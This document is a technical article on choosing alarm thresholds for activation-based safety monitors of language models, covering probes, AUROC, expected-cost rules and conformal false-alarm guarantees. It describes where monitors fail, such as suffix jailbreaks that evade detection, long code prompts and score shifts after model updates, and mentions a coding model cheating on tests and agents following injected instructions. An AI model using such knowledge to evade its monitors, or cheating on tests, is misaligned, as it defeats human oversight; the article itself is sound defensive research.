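# Setting alarm thresholds for activation-based safety monitors with distribution-free guarantees

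## What an activation monitor measures and what its threshold decides

An activation-based safety monitor is a small program that runs alongside a large language model and checks its internal computations for signs of misuse or of misbehavior by the model itself. As the model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The monitor reduces these to a single score, and a score above a fixed threshold triggers an intervention, which may be a second check by a slower, more accurate classifier, human review, a refusal, or a clamp that holds the activations within a normal range.

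Activation monitors need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that they use about a million times less compute than having another language model read the conversation. Google DeepMind has deployed such monitors in Gemini, drawing on work to detect cyberattack requests that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that uses an activation monitor to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to classifiers that need more compute.

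Choosing the threshold is a separate problem from building the score. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless users, some of whom are far more likely to be flagged than others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) reports that three open models drifted away from their usual assistant persona when simulated users disclosed emotional distress. One kind of attack works by talking a model out of that persona, so a monitor that treats the drift as suspicious can score a person in distress as high as an attacker.

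### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has an activation, which is a vector (an ordered list) of often several thousand numbers. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The further the point lies along some directions in this space, the more the model's output tends to show a particular trait.

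To find one such direction, Lu and colleagues had their three models play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and recorded the average activation for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average activation of the model's default behaviour. The resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play towards the ordinary assistant. Anthropic's summary for lay readers describes it as a measure of how "Assistant-like" the persona is. The position of a new activation along the axis is its projection. To compute it, one scales the axis to length one and takes the dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. With two dimensions instead of thousands, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). A low projection on the Assistant Axis signals drift, so a monitor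 built on it has to reverse the sign to match the convention used from here on, that a higher score means a more suspicious case.

A probe gets its direction from labels. It is a small classifier that someone trains on the activations of harmful and harmless examples, and in its linear form it computes

s = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w a list of weights and b a constant. Training picks the weights that best separate the two labels. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, needed only 3,200 labelled prompts for theirs. Apart from scale and the added constant, the arithmetic is the same as for a projection.

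Either method can give one number per token, and a conversation may run to thousands of tokens, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the numbers. The simplest is to take the average, which works when the suspicious content runs through the whole text but fails when a short harmful passage sits inside a long harmless one. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, while the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues found this problem with very long prompts made up mostly of computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in them. A linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but its false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to almost 14%, because a high score in any stretch of text can set off the alarm.

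Many designs fall in between. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that a single token with an extremely high value cannot get an entire exchange flagged. McKenzie and colleagues tried several rules and found that those that take every token into account mostly did better than the maximum on their data, probably because the stakes of a conversation tend to depend on all of it.

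### Two errors, one threshold

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Ten alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations is a rate of 1%. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, so 80 alarms in 100 attacks is a rate of 80%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so one doesn't mean much without the other. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, report that their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%.

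To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. Of these, 949,900 come from ordinary users, 50,000 from emotional users (harmless people who disclose distress or vulnerability), and 100 from adversaries trying to get harmful output from the model. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only the means differ between groups.

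| Group (all figures invented) | Conversations a day | Mean score | Flagged at threshold 2.33 | Flagged at threshold 3.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 949,900 | 0 | 1% (about 9,500) | 0.015% (about 140) |
| Emotional users | 50,000 | 1.29 | 15% (about 7,500) | 1% (about 500) |
| Adversaries | 100 | 3.17 | 80% (80) | 33% (33) |

At a threshold of 2.33 the invented monitor looks respectable. It catches four attacks in five, and its false alarm rate over all harmless users is 1.7%. But emotional users, who make up a twentieth of the harmless conversations, receive some 44% of the false alarms. (False alarms also outnumber correct ones by about 200 to one, a problem of precision that comes from the rarity of attacks.)

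If the provider wants emotional users to face the same 1% false-alarm rate as everyone else, the threshold has to sit 2.33 above their mean, at 1.29 + 2.33 = 3.62. That is higher than the average adversary's score, so detection drops from 80% to about 33%. No other threshold would fix this, because 1% false alarms and 80% detection require two bell curves of this width to have means 2.33 + 0.84 = 3.17 apart. In the invented example, the means for ordinary users and adversaries are that far apart, but those for emotional users and adversaries are only 1.88 apart. Moving the threshold only changes who bears the errors, and a better score is needed to reduce both false alarms and missed adversaries.

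### Why AUROC cannot set the threshold

Most papers grade a monitor by its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and coin-tossing gives 0.5. The invented monitor has an AUROC of about 0.98: draw one attack and one harmless conversation at random, and the attack has the higher score 98 times in 100.

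The AUROC formula contains no threshold. Adding a constant c to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, because S⁺ + c exceeds S⁻ + c exactly when S⁺ exceeds S⁻. (*proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical inference from proxy measures, proves this for any strictly increasing change of the scores.) But the same shift changes how many users the monitor flags if the threshold stays fixed. In the invented example, adding 1 to every score while leaving the threshold at 2.33 raises the share flagged from 1% to 9% of ordinary users, from 15% to 48% of emotional users, and from 80% to 97% of adversaries. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates the same effect with artificial data. A constant shift left AUROC unchanged to machine precision, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, not far above chance.

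AUROC also averages over every pairing of harmful and harmless cases, so it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. A high AUROC can therefore hide poor detection at the threshold an operator chooses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an example from an experiment on a language-model agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. The material that the tools returned contained attackers' instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and reasonably treats the sample as too small, but if the cases are independent, detecting none of 38 still makes a detection rate much above 8% implausible.

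AUROC also depends on which harmless cases are in the comparison. *The Entanglement Wall*, a 2026 study of activation probes, reports AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 for five probes on a broad mix of prompts, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Depending on the probe, between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts crossed the threshold. The gap is smaller in the invented example, but the overall AUROC of 0.98 still doesn't show that the AUROC for adversaries against emotional users alone is 0.91.

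### Learning a threshold from past cases

A provider sets the threshold with a calibration set of cases held out of training, whose scores show where harmless traffic usually falls. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule as a quantile. For a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at or below which a fraction 1 − α of the harmless calibration cases fall. With 1,000 harmless conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score.

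Applying a threshold set on old scores to new ones usually relies on the assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. A new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. Given 99 calibration conversations and one new one, for example, the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, ignoring ties. This holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but a provider can learn little about conversations on bereavement from a calibration set full of recipe requests.

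The provider also has to choose the alarm unit, which is whatever a false alarm is counted over: a token, a turn, a conversation or a user. With a 5% false alarm rate per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, as Gao points out. But turns in the same conversation are rarely independent. Without any assumption about how they depend on each other, the rate for a ten-turn conversation could be anything from 5% to 50%. More data on single turns will not narrow that range, so the provider has to calibrate on whole conversations to control the rate per conversation.

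*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) detects coordinated network scanning from web traffic rather than activations, but it illustrates how the calibration set, exchangeability and the alarm unit determine a false-alarm rate. Its calibration set consists of 299 harmless streams of requests. Each stream contributes its highest score, and the threshold is the 297th lowest of these scores. If a new harmless stream is exchangeable with the calibration streams, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 300 ranks. Three of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 3 in 300, or 1%. This rate applies to one decision per complete stream of comparable length, not to single requests or to streams ten times as long.

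### Three ways the scores can shift

Exchangeability fails when the cases a monitor meets no longer resemble those in its calibration set, and this can happen in three ways.

The harmless users in deployment may differ from those used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was reading. A change in the mix of users can also raise the false alarm rate, even if each group's scores stay the same. In the invented example, if the number of emotional users doubled at the expense of ordinary ones, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

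New attacks don't change the false alarm rate, because the scores of harmless requests stay the same, but they can greatly reduce detection. With a threshold that Tehabsim and colleagues had recalibrated on data from real users, the same detector, reading Llama-3's activations, caught 95.6% of one family of attacks and 0.2% of another, which adds a specially crafted suffix to the request. Its AUROC on the second family was still 0.918. Two normal distributions of equal width with that AUROC would have put more than half of the attacks above the threshold, so the invented example, which also uses normal distributions, probably overstates how well a real monitor would detect attacks.

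Third, the provider may change the model itself. A probe trained on the old model's activations then receives the new model's, and every group's scores may move at once. Shire and Kim froze their probes and thresholds and measured what happened across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After another Mistral update, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value and detection halved, from 74% to 37%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. To explain the changes, Shire and Kim had to account for a change in the spread of the scores as well as a constant shift like the one described above. In a second round of tests, the change in the mean and spread of scores on harmless inputs accounted for the change in the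 false alarm rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

A provider can set the threshold in four broad ways. It can assign a loss to each of the two errors and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. It can choose a tolerable false alarm rate and derive a threshold with a distribution-free guarantee, a bound that holds for any score distribution as long as the cases are exchangeable or independent. It can accumulate evidence over the turns of a conversation and raise the alarm only once the total is high enough. Or it can keep adjusting the threshold as new scores arrive, so that the false alarm rate stays near its target as the users and the model change.

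## Setting the threshold by weighing the two errors

A false alarm and a missed attack seldom do equal harm. If an alarm only triggers a second check, a harmless user may never notice it, whereas a missed attacker may get working malware. A provider that can put a number on the harm from each kind of error can choose the threshold that minimizes the expected total harm.

There is a strong case for choosing the threshold that minimizes expected cost, because expected cost accounts for how often attacks occur, how well the score separates them from harmless conversations, and how much damage each error does. A flat target, such as a 1% false alarm rate, accounts for neither the rarity of attacks nor the damage. It stays at 1% whether the monitor detects bomb-making or rude jokes, and whether an alarm triggers a second check or closes the user's account. Once the provider has assigned a cost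 to each error, no other rule for turning the same score into alarms has a lower expected cost.

### Deriving the rule

Let π be the base rate, the share of all conversations that are attacks. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. At a threshold t, the expected cost per conversation is

cost(t) = (1 − π) · C_FP · (false alarm rate at t) + π · C_FN · (miss rate at t),

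where the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. To find the cheapest rule, take one score s at a time. Write f₀(s) for how common that score is among harmless conversations and f₁(s) for how common it is among attacks. Raising an alarm at s costs (1 − π) · f₀(s) · C_FP in false alarms, and staying silent costs π · f₁(s) · C_FN in misses. The alarm is cheaper when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − π) · C_FP / (π · C_FN).

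The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common the score is among attacks than among harmless conversations. Because the rule minimizes expected loss at every score, no other rule based on the score can have a lower total expected loss. This also means no other score-based rule can catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate, because its total expected loss would then be lower.

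*Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses when an AI system should hand over a task instead of acting, credits this rule to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

The rule gives a single threshold on the score only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, as it does when attack and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. If attack scores were more widely spread than harmless ones, a very low score could also indicate an attack, and the best rule would need a second, lower threshold.

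Security teams use the same rule in terms of probabilities. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting alerts in a security operations centre, recommends raising an alert when the probability of an attack is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a miss (C_FN) is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (C_FP), the threshold is 1%. The probabilities must be calibrated: about 1% of the cases that the monitor scores at 1% should be attacks. A probe trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts will give probabilities that are far too high for live traffic, where attacks are rare, unless the provider corrects for the base rate.

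The base rate can matter as much as how bad each error is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks a new model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a needless delay. Under the rule, the regulator should block the model unless the test results are at least 100 times likelier for a safe model than for an unsafe one. Suppose the operator of a chat monitor also regards a missed attack as 100 times worse than a false alarm, but only one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. Because attacks are so rare, the operator's default should be to stay silent, and to raise an alarm only when the score is at least about 100 times likelier for an attack than for a harmless conversation.

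### Reading a cost ratio off a threshold

The rule also works backwards. Anyone who has already chosen a threshold t has acted as though

C_FN / C_FP = ((1 − π) / π) · f₀(t) / f₁(t).

In the invented example, there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every attack. Suppose for the moment that all of them score like those of ordinary users, with a mean of 0, while adversaries' scores have a mean of 3.17. The likelihood ratio at a score s is then exp(3.17 · s − 3.17² / 2), which is about 10.6 at the threshold of 2.33. Dividing 9,999 by 10.6 gives about 940. A provider that picked 2.33 to get a 1% false alarm rate therefore treats one miss as being as bad as about 940 false alarms. Its alarm goes off when the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 940.

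Emotional users change this figure because they account for almost a third of the harmless conversations that score close to 2.33. With them included, the threshold implies that a miss is about 1,310 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold of 3.62, which gives emotional users a 1% false alarm rate, implies a ratio of only about 52. Few providers would say that letting an attacker through is 52 times as bad as interrupting a harmless user and no worse, so the higher threshold looks hard to defend by this comparison.

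It becomes easier to defend if an interruption hurts a distressed person more than it hurts someone asking for a recipe. The rule can allow for this by weighting interruptions separately for each group. The table starts from the ratio of 1,310 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Best threshold | Ordinary users flagged | Emotional users flagged | Attacks caught |
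|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 1,310 false alarms | 2.33 | 1% | 15% | 80% |
| False alarms on emotional users cost five times as much | 2.70 | 0.35% | 8% | 68% |
| All false alarms cost a tenth as much | 1.53 | 6% | 41% | 95% |

The last row might describe a monitor whose alarms now trigger a quick second check instead of a refusal. Flagging 41% of emotional users would be indefensible if each were refused, but it may be reasonable if they only wait a moment longer. A provider with several interventions should therefore set a threshold for each, with the lowest for the mildest.

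### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described how they set thresholds for their Gemini misuse probes. They weighted the error rates and picked the threshold that minimised the weighted average. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. A typical hard negative is a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. They justify the weights by saying that attacks are rare (they wrote "true negatives", evidently by mistake) and that they wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts but could accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

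These weights are not costs per conversation, because they already include how common each kind of conversation is. Comparing them with the formula for expected cost, 50 stands for (1 − π) · C_FP and 5 for π · C_FN, so

C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) · (1 − π) / π.

(This assumes the weights apply to the average error in each category, which fits the paper's reported test totals.) The ratio also depends on the base rate, which the paper doesn't give. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio is 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000 false alarms per miss. If one in a million is an attack, it is about 100,000. So how bad DeepMind considers a missed attack can't be inferred from the weights alone.

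The weight of 2 on hard negatives also has to be judged against the size of the group, because a small weight on a small group doesn't by itself mean that each false alarm counts for less. If there were one hard negative for every 25 ordinary prompts, weights of 2 and 50 would value each false alarm equally. If hard negatives were rarer than that, a false alarm on a security student would count for more than one on an ordinary user. In the invented example, there is one emotional user for every 19 ordinary ones, so equal concern for each person would give emotional users a weight of 2.6 against 50 for ordinary users.

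In practice, however, the weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data that contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, with no hard negatives, and used the weight only in the scores for comparing finished monitors. The thresholds therefore did not reflect false alarms on the harmless users most likely to suffer them. On test data, the design the researchers selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn ones. A provider that wants to protect emotional users needs both a weight and those users' conversations in the data used to set the threshold.

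An appendix reports results for an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the same assumed base rate, this weighting implies a cost ratio of about 200.

| Selected probe design, test data | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack (assumed) | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
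| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| False alarms on short hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Under the earlier weighting, the probe raised about a third as many false alarms but missed about twice as many short attacks. Part of the difference may come from the choice of probe, since the weights also decided which of 100 trained copies the team kept. Kramár and colleagues considered the misses "extremely high" and raised the weight once in response. They seem to have settled on their final weights by judging which error rates were acceptable, without separately estimating the harm a miss would do.

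That is a sensible way to discover one's own preferences, but the implied ratio is less reliable than it looks, since it changed by a factor of five within one project. Early on, the team also used a different kind of rule in an automated search for better probe designs. The search judged each design by its largest weighted error, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false alarms and 4 on misses, so a false alarm rate of 0.5% counted as much as a miss rate of 25%. The team also tried fixed limits on the false alarm rate, but found them confusing because the results jumped whenever a monitor crossed a limit.

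### Activation capping, an intervention with cheap false alarms

DeepMind's weights suit a monitor whose false alarms do noticeable harm. Lu and colleagues designed an intervention for which a false alarm may cost almost nothing. Their method, activation capping, leaves the conversation running and edits the activations of a model that has drifted too far from its assistant persona. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h by

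h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the cap. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. The activation (3, 4) from the earlier example has a projection of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). With a cap of 4, the activation stays as it is. With a cap of 6, it becomes (3.6, 4.8), whose projection is 6. The "cap" is thus really a floor, because low projections are the suspicious ones on this axis.

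To choose τ, Lu and colleagues took the 912,000 responses they had used to build their map of personas, some from the default assistant and some from the model in other roles. They computed the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections and tried each as the cap over various ranges of layers. For each setting, they measured the fall in harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks, which try to get around the model's safety training by asking it to play a harmful character. They also measured any loss in performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

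The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with little or no loss in benchmark scores. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues also appear to have measured the reduction on the same prompts they used to pick the settings, which tends to exaggerate their benefit. But they then checked the chosen settings in several long conversations, including two with simulated users in distress. In those two, the capped models remained supportive but encouraged the users to seek out other people, while the uncapped models endorsed their isolation.

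Lu and colleagues didn't say how bad they considered each error, but by choosing a percentile they still decided how much capability to risk for how much safety. They set the cap at the 25th percentile, which they note is close to the average projection of the assistant's own responses. (The assistant scores higher on the axis than the average role, so they presumably counted the percentile down from the assistant's end.) That position is surprising, because if ordinary projections spread evenly around their average, a cap there would alter about half of them. This estimate is an inference, since Lu and colleagues don't report how often the cap alters ordinary responses, but Anthropic's summary describes the method as leaving most behaviour untouched.

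A cap changes an activation only by the amount it falls short, so an activation just below the cap barely moves, and its components in thousands of other directions stay the same. The user still gets an answer, and on the benchmarks the answers were about as good as before. A refusal triggered at the same threshold would turn away a large share of harmless users. In the expected-cost rule, C_FP is close to zero for a cap, so the best threshold is one at which the cap acts often.

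Later work supports part of this inference. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared Qwen's English cap with the model's average activation in 31 languages when it answers without a role. The English average was above the cap, so in English the cap may edit fewer than half of ordinary responses. The averages for the other 30 languages were all below it. A provider that used the English cap everywhere would edit the typical harmless response in each of those languages, most heavily in the languages with the least text on the web. It is unknown whether this harms the answers, because Lu and colleagues tested only English calibration in the benchmarks they used to show that capping is harmless. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the cap separately for each language.

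Other researchers have placed their caps more cautiously. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used capping to stop a coding model from cheating on its tests. They compared the projections of cheating and honest reasoning and looked for caps that would leave honest reasoning mostly unchanged. They found the same trade-off, in which a cap that alters more of the reasoning has a stronger effect. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) measures two distributions, one for wanted and one for unwanted output, and puts the cap midway between their tails.

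### Guessed costs and unseen data

The strongest objection to all these methods is that a threshold with the lowest cost on past data has no guarantee on new data, unlike the conformal thresholds in the next section. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind used the weighted-error rule to set a threshold for one of their less successful designs on data without very long prompts. On test data, that design flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones. Aiming for a particular false alarm rate doesn't protect against such shifts either. Gao's thresholds for monitoring software agents were meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on test data.

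Critics can also object that the costs are guesses. Gao states a version of the expected-cost rule but uses a limit on false alarms instead, and acknowledges that the experiments did not measure the cost of a false alarm. The harm of refusing someone who has just disclosed a bereavement is even harder to quantify.

When researchers can measure the effort each error wastes, they may find that a moderate-sounding target for false alarms is much too high. *RESCUE* (2026) studies monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems about to fail, and uses the length of each attempt to calculate whether the alarms save effort. One monitor, designed for a false alarm rate of 5%, caught 88% of failures but had an actual false alarm rate of 7.25%. Its alarms would have saved effort only at a rate below 1.01%, so even the 5% target was about five times too high.

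Defenders of the rule can reply that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states it, and that stating it at least lets other people dispute it. In the invented example, a provider that picks a 1% false alarm rate because it is a round number has implicitly chosen a ratio of 940. A provider that places the threshold exactly midway between ordinary users and adversaries, which may look neutral, has chosen 9,999.

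The two errors can be weighed without assigning a sum of money to either. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on quality control in manufacturing, weighs them only by how many times worse one is than the other. It suggests a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical parts and 5 to 10 for many consumer goods.

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. Suppose that a miss in the invented example is as bad as 940 false alarms, and that all harmless users again score like ordinary ones. A provider that guesses half or double that figure has an expected loss only 6% to 8% above the minimum. A guess ten times too low increases the loss by about half, and one ten times too high doubles it. The provider has to get the order of magnitude right for both this ratio and the base rate, because a tenfold error in either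 moves the threshold by the same amount.

This reply addresses the guesswork but not the problem of new data. An implied ratio describes the provider's choice only while scores are distributed as they were during calibration. If a model update added 1 to every score in the invented example and the threshold remained at 2.33, the provider would be acting as though a miss were as bad as about 22,000 false alarms, even though its view of the two errors had not changed.

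## Setting the threshold to guarantee a false alarm rate

A provider that doesn't know how often attacks occur, or how much harm one does, can still decide how many harmless conversations it will interrupt. It sets a limit, such as one false alarm per 100 harmless conversations, and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that limit. Statistical methods can find this threshold for any distribution of scores, without examples of attacks.

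### Why a provider might prefer a budget

The best argument for a false alarm budget is that the provider has the data needed to apply it. The expected-cost rule needs the base rate, the cost of each error and the distribution of attack scores. Attack scores are the hardest to obtain because they depend on what attackers try next. The false alarm rate depends only on harmless conversations, of which a provider has millions, so new kinds of attack don't change it.

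The provider hardly needs labels. In the invented example, one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains no attacks about 90% of the time. An attack in the sample can only raise the threshold, which reduces detection somewhat but adds no false alarms.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, go further and build the score itself from safe inputs alone. Their detectors learn which activation patterns are typical of safe text and give a high score to anything far from them. On Llama 3 8B, the better of their two detectors had an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The provider loses some accuracy but needs only safe inputs to build the score and set the threshold.

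A false alarm budget also makes the reviewers' workload predictable. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a 1% budget in the invented example means about 10,000 alarms a day, whatever the attackers do. The provider can hire enough reviewers to handle that many alarms, and an auditor can check the number more easily than a guess about the harm of a missed attack.

A monitor can keep to a false alarm budget and still be efficient, since the expected-cost thresholds already catch as many attacks as any score-based rule can at the same false alarm rate. Neyman–Pearson classification aims for the fewest misses within a limit on false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) contrasts it with methods that weight the two errors by cost, which "provide no probabilistic control on the errors".

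### The rank argument

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, attaches an error guarantee to the output of any model. It usually produces a set of plausible answers, but a monitor needs only a one-sided version. The provider freezes the monitor and scores n harmless conversations that played no part in training it. For a budget α, it then computes

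r = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the r-th largest of the n scores, and the monitor raises an alarm only when a new score is strictly above it.

To see why this works, add the score of a new harmless conversation to the n old ones, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is above the threshold exactly when it is among the r largest of the n + 1 scores. If the conversations are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so

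Pr(false alarm) = r / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The shape of the distribution doesn't enter the proof, and neither does the quality of the monitor.

With 999 harmless scores and a 1% budget, r is 10. The threshold is the tenth-largest score, so a new harmless conversation sets off an alarm if its score ranks in the top 10 of the combined 1,000.

The "+ 1" counts the new conversation itself, and leaving it out raises the false alarm rate most when the sample is small. The usual quantile rule leaves it out and sets the threshold at the score that 99% of past cases do not exceed. With 1,000 scores, that leaves ten above the threshold and gives a false alarm rate of 11 in 1,001, or 1.1%. With 100 scores, it leaves one above and gives a rate of 2 in 101, almost double the 1% limit. The conformal rule uses the highest of the 100 scores instead. With fewer than 99 scores, r is zero, and the only way to guarantee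 a 1% rate is never to raise an alarm.

The same argument works for whole conversations if we use only the highest score from each one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this approach to set alarms on the activations of models that control robots.

### Budgets for graded harm

False alarms do not all do the same harm. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size. Write Lᵢ(t) for the loss that conversation i suffers at threshold t. The loss must be monotone, which here means that it never rises as the threshold rises. It must also have a known maximum, B, and a high enough threshold must bring it within the budget. The provider then picks the lowest threshold t for which

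(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss of a new exchangeable conversation is at most α.

The provider doesn't know the new conversation's loss, so it adds B, the largest possible loss, in its place. Suppose the provider did know the loss and picked the lowest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This choice treats the old and new conversations alike, so by exchangeability the new one's expected loss at that threshold is at most α. Using B instead of the actual loss can only raise the threshold. Because losses never rise with the threshold, the new conversation's expected loss is still at most α.

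If a false alarm counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then B is 1. With 999 cases and a 1% budget, the rule allows up to nine scores above the threshold, so it gives the conformal threshold again. Suppose instead that the provider in the invented example counts a false alarm as 5 for an emotional user and 1 for an ordinary one, and sets a budget of 0.01 per harmless conversation. B is now 5, so the losses in the calibration set may add up to at most 10 − 5 = 5. Either five ordinary users or one emotional user may therefore score above the threshold. The worst-case loss B uses half the budget here, but would use only a twentieth with 9,999 cases.

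The total harm from false alarms and misses isn't monotone in the threshold, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, B, however small the budget is. A provider can therefore use conformal risk control to limit the harm from false alarms, but not to certify the threshold with the least total harm.

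*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives a way to use budget that the rule leaves unused. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% budget, the average loss was 14.21% with the original rule and 14.95% with the new method, whose sets of possible labels were 17% smaller. The improvement changes little for an ordinary alarm threshold, because the conformal threshold generally leaves less than one alarm's worth of budget unused. With 999 distinct scores and a 1% budget, it leaves none. The new method is worth considering for graded losses with few calibration cases.

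### What an average guarantee hides

Both guarantees so far are averages over the random draw of the new conversation and of the calibration set. A provider usually draws one calibration set and keeps the threshold for weeks or months. If the set's 999 conversations include unusually few high scores, the threshold will be too low, and every harmless user will face a higher false alarm rate until the next calibration.

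This effect can be calculated exactly. For each calibration score, some share of all harmless traffic scores higher. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With the threshold at the tenth-largest score, the actual false alarm rate is the tenth smallest of the 999 shares, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1%, as the guarantee requires, but the rate has a 46% chance of exceeding the budget. With 90% probability, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6%, or roughly 5,400 to 15,700 false alarms a day in the invented example.

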